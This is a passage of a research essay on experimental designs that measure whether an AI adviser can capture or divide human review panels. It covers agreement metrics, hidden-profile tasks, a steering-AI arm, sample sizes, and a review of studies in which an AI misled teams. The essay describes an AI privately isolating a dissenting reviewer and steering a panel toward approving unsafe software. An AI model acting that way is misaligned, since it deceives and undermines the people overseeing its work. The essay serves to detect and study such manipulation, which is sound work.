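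Hewitt and colleagues take the association as a sign that the models' influence is broadly desirable. That conclusion assumes that the polls changed opinions for good reasons. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt state this assumption openly in their blog post *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* It is plausible, since participants meet opposing views and balanced information. But small groups also contain confident talkers and people who defer to them, someone has to choose the briefing material, and a different sample of citizens might have moved differently. An AI that knew more than the people who wrote the briefing could also be right when it disagreed with a poll.

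Matching average shifts is also a fairly loose test. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes deliberation that moves everyone in parallel from deliberation that changes who agrees with whom. Both could produce the same average shift, so an AI could match a poll's average while changing the minds of quite different people. Kroner Dale and colleagues acknowledge that an AI could also match it with faulty arguments. They claim only that a correlation near or below zero on the benchmark should cause concern, and say that a perfect correlation is not the goal.

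A correlation over many proposals can also miss capture on a single one. If an AI discussed 64 proposals fairly and steered people on the remaining one, the correlation would barely change, and a steering AI may well target only one decision. The benchmark also measured people who had each talked to an AI alone and had no joint decision to make. A panel experiment could use the same idea and avoid these limitations by running a small poll on the decision at stake. Some panels would have no AI, but would get briefing material approved by people on both sides and a chance to question human experts. If these panels and the honest-adviser arm reached similar decisions, there would be less reason to suspect that the adviser's own framing had shaped the baseline.

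## How can one tell that a panel has been divided?

An AI can drive a panel's members apart without changing their average judgment. Suppose the five reviewers each rate the safety of the pump software from 0 to 100. Their ratings are 55, 60, 60, 60 and 65 before they talk to a steering AI, and 20, 25, 60, 95 and 100 afterwards. The mean is 60 both times, but the standard deviation, which measures how far ratings typically lie from their mean, rises from about 3 to about 34. If everyone who gives at least 50 votes for approval, a majority approves the software both times, so the division doesn't show in the decision either.

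Experimenters can look for division by checking how far members' judgments differ, whether the panel reaches a decision, whether members share what they know, and how they treat each other.

### Spread and agreement

The standard deviation is easy to calculate but does not show how the ratings are grouped. Ratings of 0, 75, 75, 75 and 75 have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 30. Ratings of 27, 27, 60, 93 and 93 have the same mean and almost the same standard deviation. In the first panel, one member disagrees with the other four, while the second has two opposing pairs and one member midway between them.

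Five ratings are too few to establish that a distribution has two separate peaks (is bimodal). Pooling the ratings of many panels can mislead. If half the panels agree on approval and half agree on rejection, the pooled ratings have two peaks even though no panel is split. It is safer to classify each panel separately as united, split into camps, or united against one member, using a rule fixed in advance.

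If members judge several items, experimenters can also measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines it as 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means that judges disagree systematically. In one of the paper's examples, two judges answer yes or no about ten items and disagree on four. By chance they would disagree about 44 percent of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.40/0.44, or about 0.1.

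Alpha is useless for a single question. With only one item, the observed and expected disagreement are equal by definition, so alpha is 0 for both sets of ratings in the opening example. To use alpha, the reviewers would have to judge several claims about the software, say ten, as true or false. Suppose they are unanimous on eight claims and split three to two on the other two, and half of all their answers are "true". Then 12 percent of the pairs of answers to the same claim differ, against 51 percent expected by chance, so alpha is 0.76. If the AI's influence raises the number of split claims to six, with half the answers still "true", alpha falls to 0.29.

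According to Appen's *Krippendorff's alpha*, a guide for people who label AI training data, Krippendorff recommends relying on data only if alpha is at least 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions if it is between 0.667 and 0.8. These limits suit coders who all apply the same rulebook. Reviewers who face a hard question could score well below these limits even if no one has divided them, so it is more useful to compare a panel's alpha with that of panels that received honest advice.

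The value also depends on how the calculation treats near misses. One set of ratings in Krippendorff's paper gives 0.743 if all disagreements count equally, and 0.849 if larger differences between the numbers count more. Artstein and Poesio caution in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that weighting disagreements this way makes the result harder to interpret. Experimenters should therefore choose the method before they see the data.

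Alpha also doesn't depend on who disagrees with whom. In the example with six split claims, alpha is 0.29 whether the same two reviewers are outvoted every time or a different two each time. Only the first pattern suggests a faction, and experimenters can find it by calculating agreement for each of the ten pairs of reviewers.

### Deadlock and delay

A divided panel may fail to decide, but under majority rule the reviewers who ended at 20, 25, 60, 95 and 100 would still approve the software by three votes to two.

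Deadlock may also be too rare to measure in a short experiment. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked 57 groups of four students to agree on the best candidate for student president, and only one group failed to agree. At that rate, 60 honestly advised panels would produce about one deadlock. If 60 steered panels produced six, the difference would be weak evidence that steering causes deadlock, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about one experiment in nine.

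Slow decisions can be a sign of milder division. When a panel runs out of time, experimenters should record its decision time as longer than the limit, since leaving it out would remove the most divided panels from the comparison. But panels can also be slow for harmless reasons, such as carefully rechecking the test log, and members who have given up on each other may vote quickly just to end the meeting.

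### Facts that stay private

Members who distrust each other may stop sharing what they know. Experimenters can test for this with a hidden profile, a group task in which members can find the best answer only by pooling facts that each of them holds separately.

Stasser and Titus created the original version for groups of students. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four of both. In some groups, every student read everything. In the others, each student read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, along with a selection of facts that made B or C look good. The members of each of these groups still had all the facts between them, but only 18 percent of the groups chose A, compared with 83 percent of the fully informed groups. When the students listed what they remembered before and after the discussion, those with partial information recalled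 more of the winner's good points afterwards, although most had read these points before they met.

The number of private facts that members mention is itself a useful measure. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more of their discussion on facts that everyone had, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much they discussed facts that only one member had. In a pump experiment that gave the patients' weights to one reviewer and the list of failed runs to another, experimenters could count which of these facts came up and whether anyone responded. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, a 2026 paper on panels of language models, gives every private note an identifier, which makes such counting easy.

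A new task needs shared facts that point to a convincing wrong answer and private facts that overturn it only when combined. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) generates its tasks for language models this way. Before using such a task on panels, experimenters should check that most people who see all the facts solve it and that most who see only the facts given to one member do not.

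Groups pool information badly even when no AI is dividing them, so poor pooling doesn't prove that a panel has been divided. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), which tests an AI facilitator on a hidden profile, describes two ordinary biases. People mention shared facts more often than private ones, and they prefer to mention facts that support the option they already like. If honestly advised panels find the best answer only 18 percent of the time, a steering AI can't lower their success by more than 18 percentage points, so the experiment needs an easier task. Pooling also fails as a measure if every member has read and understood the same log, because little is left to pool.

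### Trust, influence and conflict

A question about trust must specify whom or what the panel member is trusting. *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (2026), an audit of research on teams of people and AI, separates trust in the AI, trust between human teammates, trust in the mixed team and trust in the organisation. Division concerns trust between the human members. A reviewer who stops trusting the AI after catching it in a lie has become a better judge, but a questionnaire that combined trust in the AI with trust between members could record this as damage.

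The same ambiguity affects an experiment by Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration*. They placed 905 people in teams of three, some of which included one or two undisclosed AI teammates. AI teammates with a contrarian manner lowered both the quality of discussion and psychological safety, the feeling that one can speak up without suffering for it. But the AI was the disagreeable teammate, so people may have felt less safe with it but not with each other.

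An influence matrix records more precisely who listens to whom. *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) used a trivia game in which three people each divided influence points among the players and an AI in every round. The team's score depended on how many points went to those with the right answer, which gave players a reason to report their real opinions. On the pump panel, each reviewer could divide 100 points among the five members and the AI. If one reviewer's colleagues each gave her 20 points before talking to the AI and 5 afterwards, she has become isolated. If there are two camps, members will give most of their points to their own side.

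Because the points must add up to 100, a reviewer who gives more to the AI must give less to colleagues, even if he trusts them as much as before. Experimenters can correct for this by calculating each colleague's share of the points given to people. Low points may also reflect a fair judgment that a colleague knows little about the question, rather than a belief that she is dishonest.

Transcripts can show behaviour that members would not report. Experimenters know what each member received, so they can check whether an accusation of lying or hiding evidence is false. They can also count how often colleagues ignore one person's questions. Some people are quiet in any group, so these counts also need to be compared with those from panels given honest advice. Word choice is a less direct clue. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024) used pronoun counts as a sign of cohesion, and found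 strong cohesion in teams that managed to exclude an unhelpful, robotic-sounding AI. A team can therefore appear more united because it has a common nuisance, and that unity is weak evidence of how its members would treat a human dissenter.

The psychologist Karen Jehn's 1995 questionnaire asks members directly about conflict. Its eight items separate task conflict, which is disagreement about the work, from relationship conflict, which is personal friction. Answers run from 1 ("None") to 5 ("A lot"), according to Learning Lab's *Intragroup conflict scale*. Experimenters should report the individual scores as well as the average, because four members who answer 1 and an excluded member who answers 5 average only 1.8.

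Relationship conflict is more strongly associated with poor team performance than task conflict is. *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited*, by Yuan, Yin and Sun, combined 268 samples of teams and found an average correlation with performance of −0.28 for relationship conflict and −0.09 for task conflict. For status conflict, in which members compete for rank, the correlation was −0.38. These correlations don't show that conflict caused the poor performance, since teams may quarrel because they are failing. The questionnaires also separate the kinds of conflict imperfectly, as teams that score high on one tend to score high on the others.

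### Damage or useful dissent?

The average correlation between task conflict and team performance is small, but it varies widely between teams. Yuan and colleagues estimate that it lies between −0.48 and 0.30 in 80 percent of situations, so disagreement about the work sometimes accompanies better performance. *The paradox of intragroup conflict* (de Wit, 2013) reports an earlier meta-analysis of 116 studies. Its results for task conflict were more favourable when there was little personal friction, and when studies measured decision quality or financial results instead of overall performance. De Wit also suggests that the same argument can improve a decision and reduce trust. A panel experiment should therefore not treat a rise in task conflict as harm unless something else also gets worse.

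A panel may be right to split when the evidence is mixed, and agreeing on a wrong answer may be a worse failure. Among the students whose facts all favoured B, support for B rose from 61 percent before discussion to 75 percent after it, although A was the better candidate. A measure of agreement would have counted this as an improvement. A deceptive AI can produce the same result, and *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026) warns that giving confident members more weight does not help if the AI has made them confident in a wrong answer.

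An honest-adviser arm shows how much disagreement the evidence itself produces. Suppose the ratings within honestly advised panels have an average standard deviation of 18 points. If the figure for steered panels is 30, the AI has added 12 points of spread. If it is instead 30 in both arms, the evidence is probably dividing people. If it is only 5 in steered panels, the AI may have suppressed doubts that the reviewers ought to have had. Experimenters therefore need to test for a change in either direction.

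This comparison could mislead if an honest adviser explains the log so clearly that reviewers agree more than they would have on their own. A steered panel with an ordinary amount of disagreement would then appear divided. A third arm without any AI would reveal this. It is harder to judge an AI that splits the panel by truthfully pointing out a real difference in values, which the honest adviser may not have mentioned.

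In such cases, experimenters could give panels from both arms a new hidden profile on an unrelated subject, with no AI present. If the steered panels share fewer private facts than the others, the AI has damaged their ability to judge together. If they share just as many, they may only disagree about the pumps.

### When division leads to capture

An AI can also divide a panel to get the target position adopted. If the AI privately undermines the one reviewer who noticed the pattern in the patients' weights, her colleagues may dismiss her warning and she may eventually vote with them. A measure based on that unanimous vote would record capture but no division.

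A lone dissenter is in a weak position even without an AI. In the experiment by Stasser and Titus, 25 groups began with three members supporting one candidate and the fourth supporting another. The majority's candidate won in 24 of them, and the last group chose someone nobody had supported. All seven groups that chose candidate A even though the facts were scattered among their members had begun with at least two supporters of A. An AI trying to defeat a correct objection may therefore only need to keep a second person from supporting it. But the students had no test log to settle the matter, and a reviewer who can point to the failed runs might do better.

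To detect isolation, experimenters have to measure the panel several times.

| When | What to record | What isolation would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Before contact with the AI | Private ratings, influence points, who holds which facts | The dissenter has normal influence |
| After private contact, before the meeting | Private ratings and influence points again | Her influence has fallen before she has spoken |
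| During the meeting | Facts mentioned, replies, accusations | She raises the patients' weights and nobody responds |
| At the decision | Each member's open vote | She votes with the majority |
| Straight after the decision | A secret ballot and influence points | She still privately opposes approval |

The measurement just before the meeting matters most. If the dissenter's influence has fallen by then in steered panels but not in honestly advised ones, the AI's private messages are the likely cause, because her colleagues have not yet heard her argue. If it falls only during the meeting, they may have reacted to how she argued. Experimenters could check this by closing the private channel in a randomly chosen half of the steered panels, so that the AI can speak only to everyone at once. If the dissenter keeps her influence in those panels, the private channel made the isolation possible.

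Repeated questions about trust could make reviewers suspicious of each other. To test this, experimenters could question some panels in each arm only after the decision and compare their votes with those of panels questioned throughout.

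## How is a test with live human judges set up?

In a full panel test, many five-person panels get the same case file, and only the adviser varies. Researchers have already used most parts of this design, but in separate experiments. In the version described here, the panels decide whether to approve the pump software. The correct decision is to reject it, and the steering AI tries to get it approved.

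### Recruitment, case file and first judgment

The experimenters recruit people who can read a test log, and check with a short quiz that they understand the task. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) describes an experiment that enrolled only people who passed three screening tasks, including one on the goal of the exercise.

The experimenters then sort people into complete panels before assigning each panel to an arm at random, so that a person's arrival time doesn't affect which arm they join. In an experiment in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), people and AI agents shared 20-seat rooms and repeatedly chose which road to take. Rooms that needed more people filled first, so the number of AI agents someone met depended partly on when they arrived. The paper acknowledges that this limits causal conclusions.

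The case file contains the log of all 400 runs, the patients' weights, the standard for approval and the outcome if the panel deadlocks. It should also include how the hospital will use the pumps. *Violet Teaming in Practice* (2026), a report on an expert workshop about governing AI, found that detailed assumptions and constraints reduced unproductive "what if" debates. If the file lists children's wards among the users, a reviewer can't justify approval by assuming that they won't use the pumps. Without that detail, the case might not have a single correct answer.

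Before meeting the adviser, each reviewer privately rates the software and votes on it. These first judgments show which panels already leaned towards approval and which reviewers later changed their minds. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) also asks people beforehand what they expect of an AI facilitator and subtracts the answer from their later rating, so that general enthusiasm for AI doesn't count as an effect of the facilitator. Recording an opinion may make people defend it more stubbornly. To check for this, experimenters can let some randomly chosen panels in each arm skip the first vote.

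### The four arms

| Arm | Adviser | What the arm is for |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | None | Shows how often panels approve the software unaided |
| Honest adviser | An AI with instructions to help the panel judge accurately | Separates steering from the other effects of having an AI adviser |
| Steering AI | The same AI with instructions to obtain approval | Shows how often panels approve under pressure from the AI |
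| Skilled human | A person with the same goal, evidence and chat window as the steering AI | Shows whether the AI steers panels better than a capable person does |

The honest adviser is the hardest to specify. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) includes strict neutrality rules for an AI that discusses public policy. The AI must not argue for or against the policy, praise or criticise the user's stance, or try to make it less extreme. These rules suit questions of value, but an AI that avoided mentioning the patients' weights to seem neutral would hide the most important fact about the pumps. The honest adviser should therefore report every fact that matters. The experimenters must also decide whether it may recommend a decision. A recommendation to reject the software would probably lower the approval rate in this arm, which would make excess capture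 look larger. It is more cautious to have the adviser report the facts and leave the conclusion to the panel.

The arm without AI is necessary because an AI adviser can influence a group's decision even when it has no goal. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had groups of three divide a donation budget among charities. The AI facilitators shifted some of the allocations, although nobody had told them to favour any charity.

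Parisi and colleagues left out a human facilitator, partly because of the cost and partly because facilitators differ from one another. These differences also matter in a steering test, because if one person advised all the panels in the human arm, the result would reflect that person's skill. It is better to have several people advise several panels each, and to account in the analysis for similarities between panels that had the same adviser.

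An AI also types much faster than a person. *Deliberate Lab* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform for live group experiments whose developers added a words-per-minute setting after fast models began to dominate conversations. Slowing the AI to human speed limits the comparison to what each adviser writes. However, speed may be one of the AI's real advantages, so a few panels should talk with it at full speed.

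### Discussion, decision and debrief

The reviewers discuss the case with the adviser in a text chat for a fixed time, perhaps 30 minutes, and then vote. The vote determines their pay. If everyone on the panel earns a bonus for a correct decision, they have a reason to check the adviser's claims against the log. Comparing results under large and small bonuses would show how much capture comes from carelessness.

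Rewarding judges for agreeing could cause capture by itself. Parisi and colleagues gave groups whose members agreed more closely a greater say over how $7,200 went to charity. This suited a study of consensus, but on the pump panel it would reward a dissenter for giving in. A small bonus for a correct secret ballot would encourage her to record what she thinks.

The judges cast the secret ballot after the open vote, before anyone reveals the right answer. The experimenters then ask them whether the adviser seemed to want a particular decision and whether it was a person or an AI. They must ask before they explain the experiment, because hindsight would make the steering seem obvious. In the debrief, the experimenters reveal the adviser's goal and correct any false claims it made.

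Each panel should normally decide only one case. A panel that caught an AI lying in one case would distrust the adviser in the next, so one condition of a steering test would affect the results of later ones. Parisi and colleagues instead put every group through three conditions in random order, which requires fewer groups because each group is compared with itself.

A series of cases is useful for studying how an AI exploits trust it has earned. Musaffar and colleagues ran a trivia game in which 25 teams played 25 rounds each. The AI answered with a fixed accuracy of 75 percent for the first ten rounds, then began to mislead the team selectively. The study compared each team's average score before and after the change. Tiredness could also lower later scores, so a similar test with panels of judges would need a second set of panels whose AI adviser stayed honest throughout.

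### Varying one feature at a time

The basic test has one adviser and one set of rules. To measure how much a single feature matters, researchers can change only that feature for a random half of the panels and compare the two halves.

Letting the AI talk to judges privately in only half the panels shows how much private access raises the capture rate, and can reveal whether the AI isolates dissenters. In another set of panels, the AI could talk to judges only in private, and the judges would then meet without it. This would show whether they still accept its arguments when it isn't there to defend them.

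**Disclosure.** If panels know which advisers are human, the comparison between the AI and the skilled human also measures how people react to the labels "human" and "AI". One solution is to tell every panel with an adviser that the adviser may be a person or an AI. Participants in the road experiment knew that some players were AI-controlled, but not how many or which ones. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), 23 experienced trivia players formed nine teams and chose AI teammates that they knew only by nicknames. Real overseers usually know that they are dealing with an AI, so an additional set of panels could be told that their adviser is one, which would show the effect of disclosure.

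**Number of AIs.** Adding a second steering AI that agrees with the first would test whether judges find a false claim more convincing when two advisers appear to agree on it. The two should share one AI's message allowance, since they might otherwise persuade more people just by writing more. Adding a second AI instructed to point out errors would test a possible defence.

**Warnings.** Experimenters could warn half the panels that the adviser may be pursuing a goal of its own. They need to do this in the honest-adviser arm too, to check whether the warning makes people better judges or only more suspicious. It has only made them more suspicious if steered panels approve the software less often after a warning, but honestly advised panels start to ignore accurate information.

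Two versions each of channels, disclosure, number of AIs, warnings and bonuses make 32 combinations, and running a full-sized arm for each would be very expensive. Experimenters can instead randomise each feature separately across one set of panels, so that every panel counts in all five comparisons. This gives the average effect of each feature. Testing whether two features interact, such as whether warnings work better without private channels, takes about four times as many panels as detecting an average effect of the same size.

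### How many panels?

Suppose again that honestly advised panels approve the software 10 percent of the time and steered panels 30 percent. Experimenters usually want 80 percent power, which means an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference if the true rates are these. At the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of panels needed in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 − 0.1)² ≈ 59.

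A test with four arms, each with 59 panels of five people, needs 1,180 people. If steering raised approval only to 20 percent, each arm would need 197 panels, or 3,940 people across all four. Making three planned comparisons, with a correspondingly stricter significance level, would raise the 59 panels per arm to 79.

The comparison with a skilled human is much less sensitive. With 59 panels per arm, if the AI gets approval from 30 percent of its panels, a human would need approval from about 55 percent for the test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. So even if the test finds no significant difference, one could still be considerably more dangerous than the other.

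The panel remains the unit of analysis even when judges rate privately, because the experimenters randomise whole panels and the members of a panel hear the same adviser and influence each other. Their ratings therefore aren't independent. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the standard correction, the design effect, as 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people in each group and ρ is the intraclass correlation. With five judges per panel and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1.8, so the ratings of 300 judges in 60 panels carry as much information as those of about 167 independent judges.

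An analyst who treated all 300 as independent would underestimate the uncertainty. If the AI had no effect, a test meant to give a false alarm 5 percent of the time would give one about 14 percent of the time.

Because of the design effect, adding panels is better than enlarging them. Adding 300 people to the 60 panels, so that each has ten members instead of five, raises the effective number of judges from 167 to 214. Putting those 300 people in 60 new five-person panels raises it to 333.

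The correlation of 0.2 may be too low for ratings after a discussion. Most values in practice lie between 0 and 0.20, according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, though the range is very wide. Panel members who have just argued and reached a joint decision may give more similar ratings than members of a typical seminar group. At a correlation of 0.5, the 300 judges would provide only as much information as 100 independent judges. Experimenters should estimate the correlation from pilot panels and adjust the formula if panel sizes vary.

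Two experiments with AI agents show how much the unit of analysis matters. The road experiment had 240 human participants in 24 rooms, but its main analysis used only eight numbers, one for each block of three rooms with different shares of AI agents. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* reports 127 people in eight conditions. The number of people in each condition is consistent with a single group of 24 seats, with AI agents filling the rest. If there was only one group per condition, the experiment can't separate the effect of the AI agents from the peculiarities of that group, however many people were in it.

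### Dropouts and preregistration

Live group experiments lose data quickly because one departure can make a whole group's data unusable. Parisi and colleagues excluded every group that lost a member. By their formula, their first study needed 86 groups of three and their second needed 264. They recruited 258 and 796 people, almost exactly enough, but only 68 and 225 groups finished. These losses reduced statistical power from the planned 80 percent to about 69 percent in the first study and 73 percent in the second.

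Five-person panels are even more likely to break up. If people left independently at the rates these figures imply, 24 to 32 percent of five-person panels would break up, and experimenters would have to recruit roughly 1,550 to 1,750 people to finish with 1,180.

Excluding panels that break up can also bias the result. Suppose six of the 59 steered panels break up after meeting the AI, and 16 of the remaining 53 (30 percent) approve the software. The approval rate across all 59 panels would be 27 percent if the six would all have rejected it, and 37 percent if they would all have approved it. Experimenters should report this range, because the people who leave may be those the AI annoyed most. Experimenters can safely replace people who leave before the AI enters the chat, but anyone who joins later would have missed part of its influence.

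Some people stay in a group without joining its discussion. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) uses records of 500 groups that discussed a logic puzzle, and classes 20.1 percent of the human participants as lurkers. A silent judge still has a vote, so the analysis should keep her panel.

Deliberate Lab handles many of these practical problems. People wait in an online lobby until there are enough to form a group, and experimenters can see who has disconnected, send attention checks and replace anyone who doesn't respond. It also supports animal pseudonyms, private or group chats with an AI, and individual payments. In its first 12 months of public access, it recorded 9,195 participant entries, and people passed 75 percent of the attention checks. One team ran an election experiment with 1,000 people in groups of four, without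 AI. An AI safety researcher described a use with a similar number of people, in which one-to-one debates measure a model's persuasiveness. A panel test would combine the group format of the election experiment with the debates' measurement of AI persuasion.

Before the main experiment, the experimenters should preregister their plan by publishing it with a date, so that readers can compare it with the final analysis. The plan should specify the main outcome and comparisons, and how to count deadlocks, broken panels and cases where the AI refuses to steer. It should also fix the model version and its instructions, because after an update halfway through, later panels would meet a different AI. Parisi and colleagues had planned their analysis of consensus in advance but not their analysis of steering, so they call the steering analysis exploratory.

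Experimenters will probably try several sets of instructions for the steering AI to find the most effective one. They should do this on pilot panels and leave those panels out of the final count, because the best of many attempts usually looks better than it is. Similarly, in the study of the logic-puzzle groups, the simulation was tuned on 400 groups, and another 100 were set aside for the final evaluation.

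### Tabletop exercises and war games

In a tabletop exercise, participants play decision-makers in a developing crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs of a scenario in which rogue AI agents carry out a massive cyberattack. In each run, 11 to 14 participants, including current and former officials, played senior members of the US government. They received a briefing, discussed what to recommend to the president, and discussed it again after new information arrived. Notetakers recorded the issues that the participants' judgments depended on. The researchers made small changes to the scenario between runs, which helps exploration but would make capture rates hard to compare.

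Participants in these exercises discuss the AI, but it doesn't advise anyone. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions where the same is true, each with 15 to 20 senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands or France. The exercises do show that many experts will take part. Girven counts 52 runs of nine scenarios across RAND's whole series in about a year, slightly fewer than the 59 panels that one arm of the pump experiment needs.

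*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a war game about an Arctic crisis in which 15 military representatives from 12 NATO countries played against ChatGPT 4.0, now an old model, in the role of Russia. Each country submitted its own priorities before the group met. The group then had 30 minutes to reach a majority consensus, and if it failed, the alliance took no joint action that turn. After NATO tried to board a Russian drilling platform, the AI's response included a protest at the United Nations and staged media footage. This split the participants between those who wanted to keep up the pressure and those who feared losing the public argument.

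This looks like division, but the game can't show how much of it the AI caused, because it was run only once and had no comparison group. A human opponent might have split the participants just as much. The AI also played an adversary in the story, whereas an AI trying to steer judges would present itself as an adviser. The game was meant to test whether the AI played Russia plausibly, so it didn't measure how individual opinions changed.

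Other war games have tested AI as a planning aid. According to Breaking Defense, the US Air Force reported that AI tools made a command staff's decision-making seven times faster in a game in Las Vegas. Measuring speed does little to show whether the tools also influenced which options the staff preferred.

Experiments with random assignment can also use experts. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, had 214 national security experts in 48 teams respond to a fictional crisis between the United States and China. They randomly varied facts such as the accuracy of a new AI-enabled weapon. Language models responded to the same crisis separately, so the experiment did not measure whether AI influenced the teams. If half of 48 teams had an honest adviser and half had an AI that tried to steer them, the test could reliably detect a rise in the share of teams captured from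 10 percent to about 43 percent, but not a rise to 30 percent.

A handful of expert panels can't give a useful capture rate. If an AI failed to capture any of four panels, the true rate could still be as high as 53 percent (the upper limit of a one-sided 95 percent confidence interval). Differences between the participants also matter more with few panels to average over. A commentary in War on the Rocks points out that human players vary in ways that no experiment can adequately control.

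But experts may notice things that crowd workers would miss. In the Arctic game, the AI justified a "Scientific Safety Zone" by citing a 1974 convention on safety at sea, and the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention provides for no such zones. Most online participants would probably have let the claim pass. A few panels of hospital engineers and doctors could show which false claims about the pumps experts catch, what they ask to see, and whether they trust the case file. Experimenters could then improve the file and the steering AI before recruiting a thousand people.

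## What have experiments with AI in human groups found?

The experiments closest to a full panel test are six studies that put AI systems into human groups and measured what changed. The AI worked against the group in only one of them, and researchers did not tell it to set the members against each other in any of the six.

### An assistant that misled its team

Musaffar and colleagues built an AI to lower the team's score in the trivia game where students divide influence points among themselves and the AI. After ten normal rounds, a program decided whether the AI should answer correctly in each of the remaining 15, based on a forecast of how the students' trust in it would change.

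Twelve teams faced a program that made this forecast with a formula from psychology, in which trust rises with an adviser's successes and falls with its failures. Thirteen teams faced a program that used a neural network trained on data from human teams. Average scores fell in both groups after the tenth round. The fall was statistically significant with the neural network (p < 0.01) but not with the formula (p = 0.12), although an experiment with 12 teams could easily miss a real effect. The neural network also did significantly more damage than the formula (p < 0.05).

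The AI gave answers but never argued for them, so the damage came from bad advice, not persuasion. Some of the damage would have occurred without any strategy, because points given to an AI that answers wrongly earn the team nothing. An assistant that broke down after round ten would also have lowered the score. No team had a broken assistant or a consistently honest one for comparison. The gap between the two programs suggests that the timing of the wrong answers mattered, unless the neural network gave more of them.

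The students did become suspicious, and gave the AI's answers fewer points as its mistakes accumulated, most clearly in the teams that faced the neural network. According to Musaffar and colleagues, this distrust came only after the AI had done significant harm.

But the teams didn't learn whom to trust instead. Over the 15 rounds, the points for the most and least accurate students' answers showed only weak trends. Students of similar ability may have been hard to tell apart, or people may be slow to revise their opinions of one another. Musaffar and colleagues also suggest that the AI may have weakened the best student's influence by giving the same wrong answers as that student. That would be a form of division, but the experiment can't distinguish it from the other explanations. Such division would matter on a safety panel, because reviewers who stop believing the AI still have to decide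 which colleague has read the log correctly.

Teams learned the right answer after every round, which real panels rarely do. A hospital might take months to discover that it should have rejected the pump software, and until then the reviewers could go on trusting a misleading adviser. The delay would also make things harder for the AI, since its program needed data on who had been right so far.

Musaffar and colleagues tested whether language models would be harder to mislead than people by giving four models the records of the human games and asking them to allocate the points. The models received each player's past results, the round's chat and everyone's answers, but not the questions, because they had probably seen the answers in training. Over all 25 rounds, DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly higher than the human teams, and GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 scored slightly lower. All four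 did significantly worse once the AI began to mislead the team. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which reason step by step before they answer, had the largest drops, mainly because they had done best in the honest rounds.

In the replay, GPT-4o mini allocated points better when it could read the chat, so the students' messages contained clues about who was right that were missing from their past results. Someone investigating a suspected capture would therefore have good reason to ask for the transcript as well as the votes.

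### Shifts that nobody intended

The AI facilitators in the two charity studies by Parisi and colleagues had no target outcome. In the larger study, 225 groups each held three five-minute discussions, each about how to split a budget among three charities. One discussion had no AI. In the other two, Gemini 2.5 Flash either summarised what people had said or intervened, often with questions, when it detected problems such as premature agreement. After each discussion, every member submitted their own split.

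Parisi and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the AI would help groups agree. Neither kind of facilitator made a significant difference, but there was hardly any room for improvement, because the median agreement score after discussion was already 100 on a scale from 0 to 100.

The allocations still changed. Compared with discussions without AI, the Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less of the budget when the AI intervened to correct problems, and 3.8 points less when it summarised (p < 0.001). Three charities share each budget, so the average share is 33 percent, and 5.5 points is about a sixth of that.

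This exploratory analysis made 18 comparisons, covering nine charities and two kinds of facilitator, so about one should fall below p = 0.05 by chance. A result below 0.001 would survive a strict correction for the number of comparisons. However, members of the same group usually ended up with almost identical splits. If the statistical test counted each member separately, it treated each group's three similar splits as independent evidence and made the result look more certain than it was. A new study could settle this by naming one charity in advance and comparing whole groups.

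The transcripts suggest how a facilitator with no preference could have this effect. The AI often repeated splits that members had proposed, including unusual ones, which may have made those splits seem more reasonable. The shifts also tended to be larger for charities where people's allocations varied more. Nobody has tested this explanation, for instance by having the AI leave unusual proposals out of its summaries in half the groups. If the explanation is right, the honest adviser in a panel test needs careful checking, because even an accurate summary could favour whichever reviewer made the most extreme proposal.

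An AI can also take over much of a discussion by writing a lot. In the smaller charity study, which compared three models in 68 groups, GPT-5 mini wrote an average of 579 words per five-minute discussion and Gemini wrote 539, while the three people together wrote 100 to 116. Participants still preferred these two models to Claude Haiku 4.5, which wrote 226 words. This study had no discussions without AI, so it alone can't show whether the extra text changed what groups funded.

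Parisi and colleagues write in their abstract that participants reported greater trust in the process under the same conditions in which the facilitators steered them, but the evidence for greater trust is thin. Their published questionnaire has no question about trust. In the larger study, average ratings for satisfaction, feeling heard and the group's effectiveness were 4.4 or 4.5 out of 5 with and without AI. Participants did say they preferred the discussions with a facilitator, and many said that it had made the group more inclusive, yet the three members' shares of the conversation were about as unequal as without it. The safer conclusion is that people can like an AI facilitator while it shifts their decisions, so their approval is a poor test of its neutrality.

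### More facts without better decisions

A steering AI might try to capture a panel by influencing which facts its members discuss. Two studies show that an AI can have this influence, although its task in both was to broaden the discussion.

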